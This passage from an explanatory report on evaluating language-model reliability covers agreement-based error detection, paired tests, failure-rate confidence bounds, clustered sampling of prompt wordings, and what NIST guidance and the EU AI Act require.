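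They then used this similarity to predict which outputs were correct. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best versions of the method scored 0.85 and 0.80 on two question-answering sets and 0.76 on a set of database queries.

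The question-answering results may be too favorable, because the researchers used word overlap both to compare the answers and to mark them. A correct answer in unusual words could differ from the others and be marked wrong, which would count as a success for the method. The database query result avoids this problem because the researchers ran each query and checked what it returned. The models tested were older ones, such as Granite 13B and Codellama 34B. The pattern was weaker in a model with extra training on database queries, possibly because its errors varied less.

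### Why agreement detects guesses and misses shared errors

How well agreement indicates correctness depends on how a model responds to questions whose answers it hasn't learned. The table compares two invented models. Each has learned the answers to half the questions. It gets those right 90% of the time, and its wrong answers to them never match. The models differ only in how they answer the other half.

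| | Model that guesses | Model with misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions it doesn't know | Picks at random from 20 possible answers | Gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time |
| Accuracy of a single answer | 47.5% | 45% |
| How often two answers agree | 43% | 81% |
| Accuracy when two answers agree | 94% | 50% |

When two answers from the guessing model agree, they are very likely to be right, because two random guesses rarely match. Agreement between answers from the model with misconceptions is hardly evidence that they are right. Its answers agree almost twice as often, because it repeats its misconceptions as consistently as it repeats what it knows. Sampling more answers wouldn't help, and a majority vote over paraphrases would also return the misconception if rewording the question doesn't change the answer.

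*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) also distinguishes arbitrary errors, which repeated sampling can detect, from consistent ones, which it misses. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on a larger scale, using data from a graduate computer science course. There, 53 people sampled answers from the GPT-4.1 family to GPQA Diamond and AIME questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. Higher agreement usually went with higher accuracy, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

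| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of samples that gave the most common answer | 82% | 89% |
| Most common answer wrong, all cases | 48% | 52% |
| Cases with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Most common answer wrong in those cases | 36% | 48% |

The larger model's answers agreed with each other more often but were no more accurate. Keeping only its high-agreement answers lowered the error rate from 52% to 48%, so a program that accepted them automatically would still be wrong almost half the time. Participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later repeated the comparison with fixed versions and one prompt on 48 questions, and again found that the larger model's answers agreed more often but were equally accurate.

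Some of this agreement came from the position of the answer options. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Ding found that shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. An evaluator who keeps the options in the same order may therefore read a model's preference for one position as confidence in an answer. Asking another model may not help. In a smaller exploratory comparison, Ding also found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

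Some other results are weaker evidence against agreement than they appear. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes a 2025 study that drew fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting errors where every sample gave the same wrong answer, and 0.88 for other errors. The low figure is largely a result of selecting those errors, because samples that all mean the same thing have zero entropy, and no right answer can have less. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for agreement among answers that two models gave with at least 95% confidence. Restricting the test to those answers also leaves little variation to detect.

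The 2025 study found that such errors stayed about as common or became more common as models grew, whereas other errors would be expected to decline as models learn more. Extra reasoning may make this worse, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that it makes errors more consistent. In Ding's data, though, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%, so reasoning doesn't always make agreement less trustworthy.

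### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

Agreement can also be a poor guide when comparing models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* compared each model's accuracy with the share of questions it answered the same way in all six wordings. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (correlation −0.51), but more accurate among larger ones (+0.79).

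The negative correlation may come mostly from a few models that were hardly answering the questions. The six weakest models, from five different families, all averaged 24%, and their scores on each benchmark were almost identical, such as 25% on one and 27% on another. Models with different training would be very unlikely to match like this by answering the questions, but they would match if each always chose the same option number. Such a model is perfectly consistent and about 25% accurate. These six are roughly a quarter of the small models, enough to produce much of the negative correlation.

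The positive correlation is partly mathematical, as it was for outcome consistency in agents, because disagreement can't exceed twice the error rate. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, its answers can differ in at most 10% of pairs. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that consistency would identify the more accurate models among those of middling ability.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) gives a clearer example of errors that persist across wordings. Five models that can run on an ordinary computer answered 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 2B answered most consistently on all three datasets but was the least accurate of the four models trained to follow instructions. The fifth model, which lacked that training, was less accurate still.

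On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemma gave the same answer in all five styles to 127 of the 200 questions. Of those 127 answers, 77 were wrong, so Gemma was right 39% of the time when its answers agreed. Across all 200 questions, its most common answer was right 40% of the time. A doctor who rephrased a question and got the same answer would have had no more reason to trust it.

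This is strong evidence that unanimity didn't indicate whether an answer was correct for this model on this dataset, but weak evidence that consistency and accuracy are unrelated in general. The comparison covers only four small models that worked properly. On MedQA, Gemma's accuracy was 40% and the best model's was 49%, a difference just short of statistical significance. None of the five styles reordered the answer options, so a preference for certain positions could also have made Gemma look consistent. Hariprasad suggests that Gemma inherited stable biases from the larger model that helped train it, but didn't test this.

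Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, link consistency to a greater risk of known medical mistakes. They asked a model to produce an output with some property, such as an example of a concept, and then asked it whether the output had that property. They counted the model as consistent if it answered yes, which is a different measure from agreement across wordings. They applied 12 such tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

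They compared the results with how often models repeated mistakes from a set of 215 that clinicians had confirmed. At equal accuracy on medical exam questions, a consistency score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The evidence for this link is fragile for several reasons:

- It appears only between models, and the comparison includes at most ten of them. Within a single model, more consistency on a medical topic didn't predict more mistakes on that topic (p = 0.66).
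- It depends heavily on one test, in which a model writes an incomplete explanation and then has to recognize that it is incomplete. Without that test, the estimated effect falls by almost half and is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities within each model and topic (p = 0.24).
- A model that tends to answer yes to everything will look consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

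The study is therefore a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as proof of quality, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous.

### When the answer should change

A model can also give the same answer when it should give a different one. In the jacket problem (25% off, then 10 dollars off), raising the starting price from 80 to 120 dollars changes the answer from 50 to 80 dollars. A model that still answers 50 has not used the new price, perhaps because it repeated an answer it had learned for the original problem.

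Invariance tests can't detect this failure, because the right answer is the same in every variant. Evaluators also need paired tests, in which they change one relevant fact, leave the rest of the question alone and work out the new correct answer. The table shows how two invented systems would do on both kinds of test.

| Version of the problem | Right answer | System that ignores details | System that is sensitive to wording |
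|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reworded with synonyms | 50 | 50 | 52.50 |
| Starting price of 120 dollars | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 dollars off first, then 25% | 52.50 | 50 | 52.50 |

The first system passes the invariance test and fails both tests that require a change, while the second does the opposite. An evaluator who used only the invariance test would choose the first system, even though it ignores what the customer says.

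Paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, is a stricter score than whether the answer changed. A system that answers at random would often pass the weaker test. Suppose each pair contains two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers. A model that ignores the changed fact gets one of each pair right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50% and its paired accuracy is zero. Random guessing also gives 50% ordinary accuracy, but 25% paired accuracy. Evaluators should also record how often a wrong answer to the edited question is the old answer, to distinguish ignoring the change from making a mistake in the new calculation.

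Mancoridis and Hitzig's suite includes a test of this kind. A model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer the new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" about 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 30%, with standard errors of 12 to 13 points. The test counted only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Some failures may still come from faulty rewrites that left a correct option in place. Evaluators would have to write or check the edited questions themselves to measure only whether models notice the change.

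Like CheckList's directional tests, some paired tests need no answer key. One such test checks the rule about opposites. A forecaster that gives a 70% chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 should give a 30% chance that they won't. If it answers 70% to both questions, it has kept its answer when it should have changed it. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. An additional crime shouldn't count in a suspect's favor, even if people disagree about who deserves bail.

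A model that denies bail to everyone would pass that test, just as a model that always answers 50 passes the paraphrase test. The evaluator also needs pairs in which the decision clearly has to change, such as a suspect with no record charged with a minor offense and the same suspect with a long history of violence. In the earlier ibuprofen example, rewording the question shouldn't change the advice, but adding the pregnancy should. The evaluator should report results for both kinds of pairs, because a model can improve on either kind by getting worse on the other.

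## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

A test shows how a model did on the tested inputs, but a claim of reliability also covers untested ones. If the tested inputs are a random sample of the inputs the claim covers, an evaluator can claim a bound, such as "the failure rate on inputs like these is below 1%, with 95% confidence". The lowest bound an evaluator can claim depends mainly on how many different questions the test contained.

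### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests, and an evaluator draws n requests at random. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that failed more often than that would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

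| Claim about the failure rate | Independent trials needed, with no failures | Failures still possible per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | about 30 | up to 100,000 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | up to 10,000 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Below 0.01% | about 30,000 | up to 100 |

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works, so it depends on reporting every test. If 20 models each failed on 1% of requests, about one would complete 300 trials without a failure. A company that tested 20 versions and published only that result could not claim 95% confidence.

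One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure in 300 trials, the evaluator can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. If the developer then corrects that failure and the model passes all 300 requests on a second attempt, the limit does not return to 1%. The developer has adjusted the model to those requests, so they are no longer a random sample, and the evaluator needs new requests.

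### Why five wordings are not five trials

Suppose the 300 prompts are 60 questions in five wordings each. A model that handles one wording will probably handle the other four, so testing those four provides less information than testing four new questions would.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They describe it with the correlation between results in the same group, written ρ (rho). Here, ρ is 0 if two wordings of one question are no more alike in their results than two different questions, and 1 if all the wordings of a question always get the same mark. With m wordings per question and n prompts in total, the effective sample size is:

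effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.6, the 300 prompts count as 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 88 independent trials. The limit after a test without failures is then 3/88, or about 3.4%, more than three times the 1% that the evaluator would get by counting prompts. The table shows other test designs, also with ρ at 0.6.

| Questions | Wordings of each | Prompts | Effective sample size | Limit if there are no failures |
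|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 97 | 3.1% |
| 60 | unlimited | unlimited | 100 | 3.0% |

Going from five wordings to 20 quadruples the number of answers to test and lowers the limit by only 0.3 points. With 60 questions, the effective sample size can't exceed 60/ρ, which is 100 here. More wordings give more detail about how the model handles those 60 questions, but they can't show whether it fails on a subject the test left out.

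Repeated runs have the same limitation. Ten runs of each of the 300 prompts would produce 3,000 responses, and an evaluator who treated them as independent would report a limit of 0.1%. Questions can also resemble each other. If a program generated all 60 questions from six templates, the evaluator should treat each template as one group.

### Estimating the correlation

You can't estimate ρ from a test without failures. Every mark is the same, so the marks have no variance, and calculating a correlation would mean dividing zero by zero. The result fits any value of ρ from 0 to 1. For the 60 questions in five wordings, the limit is 1% if ρ is 0 and 5% if ρ is 1.

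The evaluator therefore has to estimate ρ from data that include failures, such as results from an earlier version of the model or from harder questions of the same type. If D is the pairwise disagreement in correctness and a is mean accuracy, then:

ρ = 1 − D / [2a(1 − a)]

In the earlier grid of ten questions, D was 14% and a was 80%, which gives a correlation ρ of 0.56. Faghih and colleagues' figures imply roughly 0.7 for Llama-3 8B on MATH-500 and 0.8 for GPT-4.1, so assuming 0.6 is not especially pessimistic. But those figures describe common errors, and rare failures may follow a different pattern. They could be spread evenly over all questions, which would make ρ 0, or confined to a few questions that the model always fails, which would make ρ 1.

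An evaluator without suitable data can count questions instead of prompts. The chance that a model passes all five wordings of a question can't be higher than its chance of passing any single wording. Sixty independent questions without a failure therefore support a limit of 3/60, or 5%, whatever the correlation. A limit below 5% requires an assumption about ρ, which the evaluator should state. The 3.4% figure is also cautious, because ρ doesn't fully determine how failures are grouped. With ρ at 0.6, the limit could be from about 2% to 3.4%.

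### Choosing which wordings to run

Evaluators can rarely test every possible wording. Romanou and colleagues carried out more than 1,800 benchmark runs for the Brittlebench study, even with only one run per prompt.

An evaluator who wants only the average failure rate can draw one random wording for each of many questions. This uses no prompts on repeated questions, but it can't measure consistency because there are no pairs of wordings to compare. A compromise is to use 300 prompts on 240 questions, with 180 questions asked in one wording and 60 in two. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/240, or 1.25%, however strongly failures on two wordings of the same question are correlated. If there are failures, the 60 pairs give a rough estimate of how often answers to the two wordings disagree.

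A random draw also needs a population to draw from, and the best one is usually a record of what people have written to the system. Suppose 20% of those messages contain typos. An evaluator could draw half the test from messages with typos to learn more about them, then weight the results by actual use. If the system fails on 1% of messages without typos and 4% of those with them, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%, or 1.6%. Without the weights, the evaluator would report 2.5%.

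When the wordings are prompt templates, a statistical model can replace many of the runs. PromptEval, which Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs each template on a small share of the questions and estimates the remaining results. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the quality of the template minus the difficulty of the question, so each answer adds information about both. On MMLU, the researchers estimated how accuracy varied across 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full.

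The simple version assumes that a good template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by about the same amount on every question. That is a fair starting assumption for templates but a doubtful one for paraphrases written separately for each question, because Sadrieh found that the effect of a wording depends largely on the example. A method that fills in missing results from general patterns will also tend to miss a rare failure confined to one wording of one question.

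Later work uses similar models to choose the questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, use the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In adaptive testing, researchers first estimate the difficulty of each question from many models' answers. When they test a new model, they update their estimate of its ability as it answers and pick whichever remaining question will be most informative. Under the Rasch model, that is a question the language model has an even chance of getting right. A question it has a 95% chance of getting right gives less than a fifth as much information.

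On a set of online comments, estimated ability had a 0.99 correlation with average score. Both measures used the same full test set, so the correlation shows that the two scales agree but not how accurate a shortened test is. Truong and colleagues select questions rather than wordings, although an evaluator could estimate a difficulty for each wording in the same way. Adaptive tests are useful for estimating average ability with fewer inputs, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them because they don't choose inputs at random.

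### Intervals for questions, wordings and runs

When a model sometimes fails, evaluators usually report its accuracy with a margin of error. The right margin depends on what the score is supposed to predict. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

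NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because a different selection of questions might have favored the other model.

Marks also vary between wordings of the same question and between runs of the same wording. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 200 questions in five wordings each, with two runs per wording, and its accuracy is 85%. Of the variance in marks, 60% is between questions, 25% between wordings of the same question and 15% between runs.

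| What the margin covers | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| New runs of the same prompts | ±0.6 points |
| New wordings of the same questions, and new runs | ±1.3 points |
| New questions, wordings and runs | ±4.0 points |
| All 2,000 answers treated as independent | ±1.6 points |

The calculation for these figures starts with the variance of the marks, 0.85 × 0.15, and splits it into the three shares. It divides the first share by the 200 questions, the second by the 1,000 prompts and the third by the 2,000 answers. It then adds the results for the shares that could change, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96.

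The last row shows a common mistake, which here makes the margin for new questions look less than half as wide as it is. An evaluator can avoid it without knowing the three shares by using a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results. A program picks 200 questions at random, allowing repeats, takes all ten answers to each and calculates the accuracy. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of these accuracies. Drawing single answers instead of whole questions would reproduce the mistake.

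When questions share templates, the choice of templates adds its own margin of error. If all 200 questions use the same five templates, and accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, that margin is about 1.8 points. Using more templates would reduce it, but writing more questions for the same five would not.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. When they applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. However, it relies on more assumptions about the data, and evaluators can check only some of them.

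The statistical model also helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or runs. According to NIST, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a task with tables of data and a task on logical fallacies. Results for the same question were more consistent across runs on the table task, while results varied less between questions on the fallacy task. With the same budget, extra questions would help more on the table task and extra runs more on the fallacy task. The published analysis does not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs, but an evaluator could add a term for wording to the model.

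### What official texts require

NIST's main guidance on AI risk is its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from 2023. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance under a variety of circumstances. Organizations that follow it should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the framework treats "valid and reliable" as the base for its other qualities of trustworthy AI. The framework sets no maximum failure rate and leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence").

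NIST AI 800-2, which is also voluntary, gives more detailed guidance on benchmarks. It covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). NIST released the first public draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, but does not appear to have published a final version. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, issued its own best practices in July (NAAIMES, 2026). They do not cover interpreting results, which is the step where an evaluator turns a score into a claim.

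The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on accuracy and robustness apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, not to every chatbot. Under the law's original text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with them. Typos and unusual phrasing plausibly fall under this rule, though the article doesn't mention them.

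Article 15 gives no minimum accuracy, number of trials or confidence level. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page says that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. In the system's instructions, the developer has to declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Since the law doesn't specify the metric, one company could declare accuracy on a single wording and another mean accuracy across wordings, and buyers could not compare the two figures directly.

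The Act is somewhat stricter about procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they can't choose a passing threshold after seeing the results. But developers still set the threshold themselves, and the article doesn't require testers to account for the similarity between wordings of one question.

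The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed these rules. According to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission approves and officially lists a standard, authorities will presume that a system that follows it complies with the law, unless they can show otherwise.

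The robustness standard is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, gives August 4, 2026 as the standard's start date, 16 months before the first of the new rules applies. DIN gives the same date for the accuracy standard. The work may be further along than the date suggests, because a plan from May 2025 put both subjects in one document. DIN describes that document as a set of high-level requirements, with a method for adapting them to particular fields. Such a standard would be more likely to explain how to choose a failure rate than to set one for every system.

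### What the limit does not cover

A bounded claim has to name the system, the failure and the inputs. For example, "This version of the model, with this system prompt and at temperature 1, gave no incorrect refund advice in response to 300 customer messages drawn at random from those sent in October. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on such messages is below 1%." Pan and colleagues similarly require a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. Without the first two, a reader can't tell what the 1% refers to.

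The calculation applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose the company opens the service to a new country, and a tenth of the messages are now unlike any in the test. The failure rate on those messages could be anything up to 100%, so the overall limit rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. The true rate is probably much lower, but the company needs to test a sample of the new messages to show that, because even 3,000 more trials like the original 300 wouldn't include any.

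The choice of tests also limits comparisons between models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built. A narrow margin of error on those scores doesn't show that the tests include the situations where the model would do harm.

Any change to the system can also make the evidence outdated. Pan and colleagues argue that developers should document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow, and retest whatever it may have affected. Even an update that raises average accuracy can introduce failures on inputs that the old version handled. Rerunning the old test is a good way to find such failures if the developer hasn't trained the new version on it. But the limit for the new version has to come from its own results.

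Some changes happen without an update, such as when users start asking about new subjects. NIST published a report in March 2026 on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, which it says organizations increasingly need to do. Monitoring can show the failure rate in actual use, but only if the operator counts uses as well as failures. Ten reports of bad refund advice would mean a reported failure rate of 1% if the system had handled 1,000 requests, but 0.001% if it had handled a million. The actual rate could be higher, because customers who don't notice that the advice was wrong won't report it.
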